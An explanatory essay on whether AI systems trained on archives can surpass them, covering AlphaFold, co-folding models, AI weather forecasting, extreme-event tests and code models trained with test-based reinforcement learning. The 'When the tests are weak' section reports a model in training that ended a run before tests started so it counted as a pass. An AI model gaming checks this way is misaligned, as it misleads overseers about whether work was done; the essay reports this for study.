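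### Whether the network learned what makes a shape stable

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. If AlphaFold had learned to estimate something like that energy, it would have a rule that applies to any fold. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that it had, and that it needed the related sequences only to narrow down an astronomical number of possible shapes. AlphaFold would then be able to evaluate shapes well, as the Go programs evaluate positions, but would rely on evolutionary data for its search.

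They tested this by taking the related sequences away. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence together with a candidate structure, some candidates nearly right and others badly wrong. They blanked out the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains, so that these could not give the answer away. AlphaFold then produced a structure, and they scored the candidate as

confidence in local detail × confidence in overall shape × similarity of AlphaFold's output to the candidate

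On 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, this score's rank correlation with the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a program with a hand-written energy formula, and 0.831 for the best specialised network. The score should have been a poor guide to quality if the network had learned nothing general about stability. AlphaFold predicted the same proteins badly when given neither candidates nor related sequences, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find on its own.

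AlphaFold may have been trained on some of those proteins, but it also ranked candidate structures for the 2020 CASP targets better than any method entered in that contest. The results support the idea that the network learned something general, though how broadly it applies is less clear. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study of one protein's binding partners, also found evidence of a learned energy function, but concluded that it was unlikely to resemble the natural one except near stable shapes.

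### Proteins with more than one shape

Some proteins, called fold switchers, take on a quite different fold when conditions in the cell change. A program that models their energy accurately should predict both folds, while one that has memorised the archive should predict only the folds it was trained on.

DeepMind had not published the list of structures AlphaFold was trained on, so *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* used OpenFold's list to identify the fold switchers that were probably included. A 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, gives the results. Several versions of AlphaFold generated about 300,000 structures for 92 fold switchers with both shapes in the training set, and found the alternative fold in 35 percent of cases. They succeeded with one of seven proteins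 outside the training set.

Seven proteins are too few to prove much, since a model with a true success rate of 35 percent would still succeed on at most one of them about 23 percent of the time. AlphaFold 2 also sometimes predicted a structure that contradicted strong signals in the related sequences. This result is more telling because it is hard to explain unless the model was reproducing a structure from its training data.

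Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé ran a cleaner test. They retrained AlphaFold 2's network on an archive from which they had removed the alternative shapes, and called the result CFold. It predicted 57 percent of the missing shapes correctly. Most of these involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, then tested CFold on eight fold switchers from six protein families. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* concludes that CFold consistently failed on fold switchers whose second shape was not in its training data, and other network designs have had similar trouble.

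The coverage limit on alternative shapes has therefore *failed* for modest movements and *held so far* for complete changes of fold. The archive makes complete changes harder to predict because it usually contains one shape per protein, and training a program to reproduce that shape does little to make it predict another.

### Complexes and unfamiliar drugs

Most proteins work by binding to something else, and the archive covers these combinations less well than it covers single chains. In 2012 *How Many Protein-Protein Interactions Types Exist in Nature?* estimated that the archive contained fewer than half of the ways in which proteins fit together, and that laboratories would need roughly 25 more years to find almost all of them. That forecast is about the archive, and nobody can check it before the late 2030s. Without waiting for the missing structures, DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2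 on complexes of several proteins, which made it the best program at the time for predicting them. Related sequences can still help to predict complexes, because proteins that bind to each other often evolve together.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Small molecules that bind to proteins are called *ligands* and include most drugs. A newly synthesised drug has no evolutionary history, so no table of relatives can indicate where it binds to the protein. Ahdritz and colleagues had noted that nobody had shown that AlphaFold 2's design worked on problems without such evolutionary evidence.

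*Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, on 2,600 precise structures of proteins with ligands, all published after the programs' training cutoff. The test, called Runs N' Poses, sorts the structures by how closely the ligand and its binding site resemble something in the training data. All four programs became much less accurate as that resemblance decreased. Accuracy dropped even when the protein resembled one in the training data and only the ligand was positioned somewhat differently.

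A prediction counts as a success if the ligand lies within 2 Å of its true position and the contacts between ligand and protein are mostly right. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* describes an almost linear decline in the success rate, to about 20 percent for the least familiar group. Apheris has a commercial interest in the finding because it helps drug companies train such programs on their private data, but its summary matches Škrinjar's conclusion that the programs largely memorise.

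Matthew Masters and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2025. They altered the binding sites of proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind, but the programs often still placed it there. A program that had learned the chemistry of binding should have moved it.

The results differ for familiar proteins, even with new ligands. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and the newer Boltz-2 on one binding site of a coronavirus protein. The three models placed the ligands more accurately than a conventional docking program, which tries out positions and scores each with a formula, but they missed the rare cases in which the protein changed shape to make room. The docking program was better at choosing which untested molecules were likely to bind at all.

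The gap on unfamiliar complexes narrowed in 2026. In February, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses. Doubling a success rate of about 20 percent still leaves many wrong predictions, so the coverage limit for protein–ligand complexes has *held so far*, though less firmly than in 2025. The company has not disclosed how the system works or all of its training data. If the gain came from a better method, it would weaken the case for a ceiling, as AlphaFold 2 did for single chains, but training data with more ligands would only have raised the ceiling.

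## Weather forecasting: exceeding the model that made the data

AI weather models learn from an archive produced partly by the forecasting program they compete with. That program belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many meteorologists consider it the best of its kind. It starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another.

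Observations alone would make awkward training data, because weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps. Most AI models therefore learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics model to fill the gaps. The model forecasts a few hours ahead, the forecast is corrected towards what the instruments recorded, and the corrected state becomes the starting point for the next short forecast. For a single temperature, the correction amounts to

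reconstructed value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = f² / (f² + o²)

where f is the typical error of the forecast and o that of the instrument. If the forecast is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 17 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, then K is 0.8 and the reanalysis records 17.6 °C. Far from any instrument, the value is mostly the model's own forecast.

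ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers the globe from 1940 onwards on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. ECMWF made it with the 2016 version of its physics model, so one could expect a network trained on ERA5 to learn that model's errors and at best match its forecasts.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a dated prediction. Researchers did publish doubts, but on other grounds. *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2019) reported networks that beat simple methods up to three days ahead but did not beat an operational physics model. *Improving data-driven global weather prediction*, a later paper on an improved network, called it unsurprising that the best physics model still performed better. In 2020 a group at the Technical University of Munich matched a coarse version of ECMWF's model and wrote that it would be "very difficult to increase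 the performance" with the data then available.

Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, thought physics models might one day become obsolete, but only after several "fundamental breakthroughs". They worried that networks would violate physical laws and have too few extreme events to learn from. A given place in Germany, for example, has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade. ECMWF had published an early attempt to replace the physics model with a network, but according to its *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, weather centres treated such work as a testbed, not a serious alternative.

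### GraphCast and GenCast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that Google DeepMind trained on 39 years of ERA5. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Feeding its predictions back in extends the forecast, and a ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip. Training penalised the squared difference between the prediction and ERA5, at first over a single step and eventually over 12 steps, or three days. The network was therefore trained to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions, unlike Tesauro's backgammon imitators.

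GraphCast makes one forecast. Its successor GenCast makes an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, explain that GenCast starts each step from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so that each run gives a different possible future. They scored it with

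CRPS = (average distance of the forecasts from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between the forecasts)

where the second average includes each forecast paired with itself, and lower is better. If the outcome is 21 °C, forecasts of 20 and 24 °C score 2 − 1 = 1, while two forecasts of 24 °C score 3. The formula penalises an ensemble for being confidently wrong.

| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
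| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2018 |
| Opponent at ECMWF | HRES, its most detailed single forecast | ENS, its ensemble of 50 |
| Test year | 2018 | 2019 |
| Longest lead time | 10 days | 15 days |
| Targets | 1,380 | 1,320 |
| Targets on which the network was significantly better | 89.9% | 97.2% |

A target is one quantity, such as temperature at a certain height, at one lead time. Neighbouring targets are closely related, so the 1,380 results are not independent. The targets GraphCast lost were mostly in the stratosphere, where its training gave errors the least weight. Excluding the highest level tested, it won 96.9 percent of the remaining targets.

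ECMWF then built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF (2025) announced on 25 February 2025 that AIFS was running operationally beside the physics model, with gains of up to 20 percent on some measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables. The physics model had been improving too. Haiden and Chevallier write in *Forecast performance 2025* that its November 2024 upgrade brought the largest single gain in its ensemble's upper-air scores since 2011. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 and says AIFS now also forecasts waves and snow cover.

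The TUM group's prediction is hard to score because GraphCast learned from the same archive and much the same years, but on a far finer grid. If "the data that is currently available" meant all of ERA5, the prediction failed within about two years. If it meant only the coarse version the group had used, GraphCast provides little evidence either way.

### Why the student can win

ERA5 is closer to a record of the weather than to a record of ECMWF's forecasts, because observations correct the physics model at least twice a day. Suppose the model drifts one degree too warm over three days in some valley. In ERA5, thermometer readings correct the temperature before the drift builds up, so a network trained on ERA5 learns roughly how the valley's temperature changed. If DeepMind had trained on the physics model's three-day forecasts instead, the network would have learned the drift too. The scoring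 also compares each forecast with the weather that followed, as reconstructed from later observations, rather than with the older model's prediction.

Some of GraphCast's advantage came from hedging. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has an average squared error of 0 if it is right and 100 if it is wrong, so 50 overall. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 25, even though that outcome will not happen. Training on squared error encourages such blurred forecasts, while a physics model always predicts one specific outcome. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both systems' forecasts by the amount that worked best for each, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0 percent of the targets. GenCast's win is stronger evidence because both systems were ensembles, which can represent uncertainty with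 a range of forecasts.

A reanalysis may also be a poor standard for judging forecasts, because it contains model output. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) checked two AI ensembles against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still predicted unusually hot temperatures better than ECMWF's ensemble did, though by a smaller margin than when scored against ECMWF's own reanalysis.

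Errors in the training archive that observations do not correct can still limit a network. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the full strength of tropical cyclones, and global AI models long predicted cyclones' paths much better than their intensity. Better data raised this limit. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a Google model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast intensity better than specialised physics models with far finer grids.

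The demonstrator limit failed on average skill, since networks trained only to imitate a reanalysis now forecast better than the model used to make it. ECMWF's *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* points out that the networks still rely on that model for their starting conditions as well as their training data. That may change. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes an experimental version of AIFS trained directly on observations.

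### Removing the strongest cyclones

Average skill is a poor test of the coverage limit, because extreme events hardly affect an average. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the limit directly by deleting the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. This turned those storms into artificial *gray swans*, events that are physically possible but absent from the record.

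Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues therefore removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which took out nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second training set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping those storms. A third set lacked strong storms only from the western Pacific, and a fourth only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these sets and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

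The networks trained with strong cyclones and those trained without a random quarter of the data both forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Without strong cyclones in training, the pressure in a typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

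The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The network trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the strongest ones. Its training data also contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing moisture.

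Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without any strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did as well as the networks trained on everything. The North Atlantic version also clearly beat the one trained without any strong cyclones. Forecast accuracy collapsed for this one kind of event only when no similar event remained anywhere in the training data, whereas accuracy on proteins declined gradually as Ahdritz and colleagues narrowed the training set.

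The experiment covers one older model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI models because they learn in much the same way, which is plausible but untested.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought the Dubai area 60 mm of rain in 12 hours according to ERA5, almost twice the local maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more, so the forecasts are not clear evidence against the coverage limit.

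To test whether GraphCast had learned from heavier storms elsewhere, the researchers continued its training on altered data in which no similar storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm of rain. Its new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The researchers use the term *translocation* for learning from stronger events in other places, as opposed to extrapolating from weaker local ones. This test is less clean than the one with cyclones, because the extra training taught an already trained network a false rule about rain instead of withholding heavier rain from the start.

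Missing examples only partly explain weak forecasts of extremes. The five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023 brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to blurring, which smooths away small areas of intense rain.

### The dispute over records

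Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 of a place on land breaking its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. On these cases the physics-based model HRES beat GraphCast and two other AI models at nearly all lead times, even though most of the AI models were better on average. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record.

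Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is always milder than the most extreme of them. Selecting only cases where an extreme occurred therefore favours a model that forecasts a single outcome instead of the average. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also tested cases in which both forecasts exceeded the record, whether or not the record was then broken, and HRES still did better.

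Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022 with those of two AI models, the operational version of GenCast and a newer Google model, WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities for record heat were 21 and 24 percent better than ECMWF's, measured by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Between 39 and 45 percent of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction brought ECMWF's share down to a similar level, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

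The ranking of the AI ensembles and ECMWF's ensemble depended on which data the forecasts were checked against. The ERA5 reconstruction showed 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational reconstruction showed 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles were clearly better when checked against the operational reconstruction, which they had also been tuned on. When checked against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble was better at predicting records three days ahead. When checked against weather station measurements, the AI models were better by 7 and 10 percent at three days and by more at three and a half days.

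Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had written in April that AI ensembles probably have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because they learn from the same ERA5 data. If they meant that the ensembles would do worse than the physics model, they were wrong about heat. Evidence on cyclones is mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested newer AI ensembles on 178 cyclones and found that the two operational ones beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe.

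A local record is a weak test of the coverage limit, because the same weather may be common elsewhere. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would be ordinary in southern Spain. The claim that AI models must do worse than physics models on local heat records has *failed* with the newest ensembles. For storms stronger than any comparable storm in the training data, the coverage limit has *held so far*, though the only direct test used FourCastNet. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out such a limit.

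## Computer code: from imitating public code to passing tests

Public code, like a file of chess games, records human choices. It contains good programs, student exercises and many bugs. The demonstrator limit implies that a model trained to continue such code should write average code, bugs included. But anyone can check a program by running it.

The best early evidence for the prediction is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, each with a description of a short function and a few unit tests. Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt. They expected a strong student who had taken an introductory course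 to solve more than Codex did, although Codex had trained on far more code than any programmer reads in a career.

Chen and colleagues then tested how bugs in the surrounding code affected what Codex wrote. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 problems, with errors such as counting one item too few. Before each test problem they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy examples, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues explained that a model trained to continue text will complete "confused code with confused code", even if it is able to write better code. They thought the problem would probably persist or get worse with more data and larger models, but gave no date.

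Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with three correct ones, so its ordinary output understated its ability. This weakens the prediction somewhat, because it suggests that the model had learned from imitation to write both good and bad code, and that it produced a mixture by default.

Other models had the same weakness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing a function from its opening lines. They succeeded 41 to 55 percent of the time when the opening was sound, but only 0.5 to 3 percent when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no opening lines, succeeding 4 to 9 percent of the time, than with a buggy opening. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models still produced known bugs more often than the corresponding fixes, even though their training data contained more fixes overall.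 By one measure, the same models gave the fixes higher probability than the bugs, which again suggests that they can recognise better code than they usually write.

### From choosing programs to training on them

Chen and colleagues also used Codex to generate 100 programs for each problem. At least one program was correct for 70.2 percent of the problems, which made it worthwhile to generate many programs and test them.

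DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, did this on a large scale in programming contests. Contestants receive a problem with a few example inputs and outputs, and the organisers run their programs on hidden tests. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten, starting with the largest groups. This grouping works as a kind of vote, like the one in the chess experiment, because correct programs all give the same outputs while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

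*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that AlphaCode performed roughly as well as the median competitor, with no evidence that it copied important parts of earlier solutions. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3 percent against more than 5,000 people.

AlphaCode used tests mainly to choose among finished programs. Developers later used them to train the model itself, with reinforcement learning:

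1. The model writes several programs for the same problem.
2. A computer runs the tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that the programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model moves on to new problems, and the cycle repeats.

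A common version of this method, called GRPO, gives program i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

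Training on tests rewards any program that passes, even if nobody would have written it that way, and a strict time limit can favour programs faster than any in the training data. The demonstrator limit therefore doesn't apply where a good test exists. The supply limit also loosens, because the model can attempt each problem any number of times, though someone still has to provide the problems and tests. But training can only reinforce programs that the model writes, and this became the main point of dispute.

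### Contest results from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI trained its reasoning models, beginning with o1 in 2024, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning. Their contest results improved quickly:

| Contest | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) 2024 | OpenAI: 49th percentile, just short of bronze | Ahead of the AI |
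| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI: second | First |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: sixth, with 330 human contestants | Ahead of the AI |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals, 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI: 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, while the AtCoder finals in Japan draw some of the world's best competitive programmers. OpenAI reported that its 2024 IOI system would have passed the gold threshold if allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. The system could already write many of the solutions, but not often enough to reach gold within the 50-submission limit.

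This had changed by the 2025 ICPC finals. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI as saying that OpenAI's system solved 11 of the 12 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. He added that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

AtCoder's heuristic division sets open-ended problems, where a solution can always be improved. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho) narrowly beat OpenAI's model after ten hours. The organisers of the 2026 final chose a problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI's model won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

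OpenAI's system won the algorithm division the next day without internet access. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said its systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports.

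NVIDIA's IOI result complicates the account, because the larger of its two models was trained for the contest only by imitation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that this model learned to imitate reasoning written by other models. During the contest, the winning system also repeatedly wrote, evaluated and revised its solutions. On the 2025 problems, training raised a smaller NVIDIA model's score from 130 points to 291, and this cycle of revision then raised it to 468, a slightly larger gain.

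Contests have precise instructions and thorough hidden tests, while everyday software projects often have neither. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But Epoch AI, a research group, found in November that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task drawn from its own work, which includes more than programming. Unit tests rarely measure whether a program will be easy to maintain, or whether the customer asked for the right thing.

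The prediction that models would write only average code has been *overtaken* for problems with good tests. Models that imitated public code did produce the expected bugs, and Codex performed worse than a good student. Later systems that added search and training on tests beat the best human contestants. For software that tests can't fully check, contest results are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

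### When the tests are weak

Training on tests rewards any program that passes, even one that does not do the job. Suppose a function should sort any list, but the tests cover only three lists. A program that stores the three correct answers and returns them will pass. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a model in training that wrote code to end the run before all the tests had started, which the system counted as a pass.

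Weak tests also let through programs with unintentional errors. When DeepMind built AlphaCode, it examined one passing program for each of 50 problems from several test collections. About 30 percent of the programs for HumanEval problems were wrong, as were 60 percent of those for APPS, a larger collection. In DeepMind's own collection, which had about 200 tests per problem, 4 percent were wrong.

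A weak test therefore creates something like the judge limit, with the test in place of a human rater. Training does not improve qualities the test doesn't measure, and may make them worse if neglecting them helps a program pass. The problem can grow as a model gets better at finding ways to pass, so developers have to improve the tests as well as the model.

### AlphaEvolve and a faster way to multiply

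Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, finds better programs without retraining the language model that writes them. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The language model proposes changes, a computer scores each new version, and the most promising versions go into the prompts for the next round.

One of its results concerns multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The product of two 4-by-4 matrices has 16 entries, each a sum of four products, so the usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by first adding and subtracting some of the entries. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks. Strassen's method then takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total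 of 49.

AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Some older methods need 48 or fewer, but they assume that a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true when the entries are themselves smaller matrices, or blocks. The new method works on blocks, so it can be used again inside each block, and the saving grows. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes five levels, so the new method needs 48⁵ multiplications, about 10 percent fewer than 49⁵. The practical gain is small because mathematicians already knew methods that need fewer multiplications on enormous matrices.

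The result is still clear evidence against a demonstrator limit on the whole system. The language model had learned from human code, but the 48-step method was better than any comparable method people had published. The success also cannot be explained by a weak test, because algebra shows whether the 48 products give the right answer for every possible matrix.

### Whether the training adds ability

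AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged, so it doesn't settle what reinforcement learning does to a model. Training on tests could teach new ways to solve problems, or it could just make the model use its existing ones more reliably. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

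pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 2 percent at k = 1, 28 percent at k = 16, 73 percent at k = 64 and about 99 percent at k = 256. A model can therefore solve a problem that it nearly always fails, if it is given enough attempts.

In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

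1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k answers that include a correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models were better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually passed them. One run on competition mathematics gave these percentages on problems held back from training:

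| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The results on code were similar. Yue and colleagues compared the two models on part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model also solved. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so this is not a comparison with a raw base model. Code is still a useful test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, while a mathematics answer can sometimes be a lucky guess.

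An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its average pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99 percent. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 90 percent but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The trained model is far more useful for most purposes, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

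*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which training shifts probability among strategies that apply to many problems. The model can explain why the curves cross, but it cannot represent learning an entirely new strategy, because every strategy in it has some probability from the start.

Yue and colleagues think the difficulty is exploration. A Go program can start from random moves because the number of legal moves is manageable, but a language model that writes random text will almost never produce a working program. The model therefore has to stay close to what it learned in pretraining and seldom tries anything else. They found that training a model to copy a stronger model's answers raised pass@k across the range of k, so in their tests imitation broadened the model's abilities, unlike reinforcement learning. They limited their conclusion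 to current methods and suggested better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as possible remedies.

### The replies

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA soon replied that the training had been too short. In their May 2025 paper, *ProRL*, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it was given, and that it improved most on tasks where the starting model had done worst.

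Such a broad mixture makes it hard to tell which data taught the model what. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming language for it and made new puzzles, so that neither the language nor the solutions could have been in the training data. On 100 test puzzles of one type, the starting model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each.

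Ordinary training also failed, since no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, still producing almost no complete solutions. Starting from that stalled model, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. It kept failing more than 99 percent of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly found a method that worked and eventually solved all the test puzzles.

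Failing all 12,800 attempts suggests an average success rate below about 0.03 percent. It does not prove that a solution was impossible, since, as Yue and colleagues note, random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. But going from that rate to 100 percent is hard to describe as merely more reliable use of an existing skill. In a separate set of tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models coped with harder versions and combinations of familiar problems but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

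Other researchers think both effects happen in the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts. As training continued, a larger number stopped being solvable within that limit, so the average did not show the gain. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes learning only from the worse answers in each group. This makes failures less likely without pushing the model further toward the correct answers it already favors, and it largely preserved the variety of the model's answers.

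### The evidence from late 2026

The broadest check supports the sceptics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models and split each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 successes on physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5 percent held up on closer examination.

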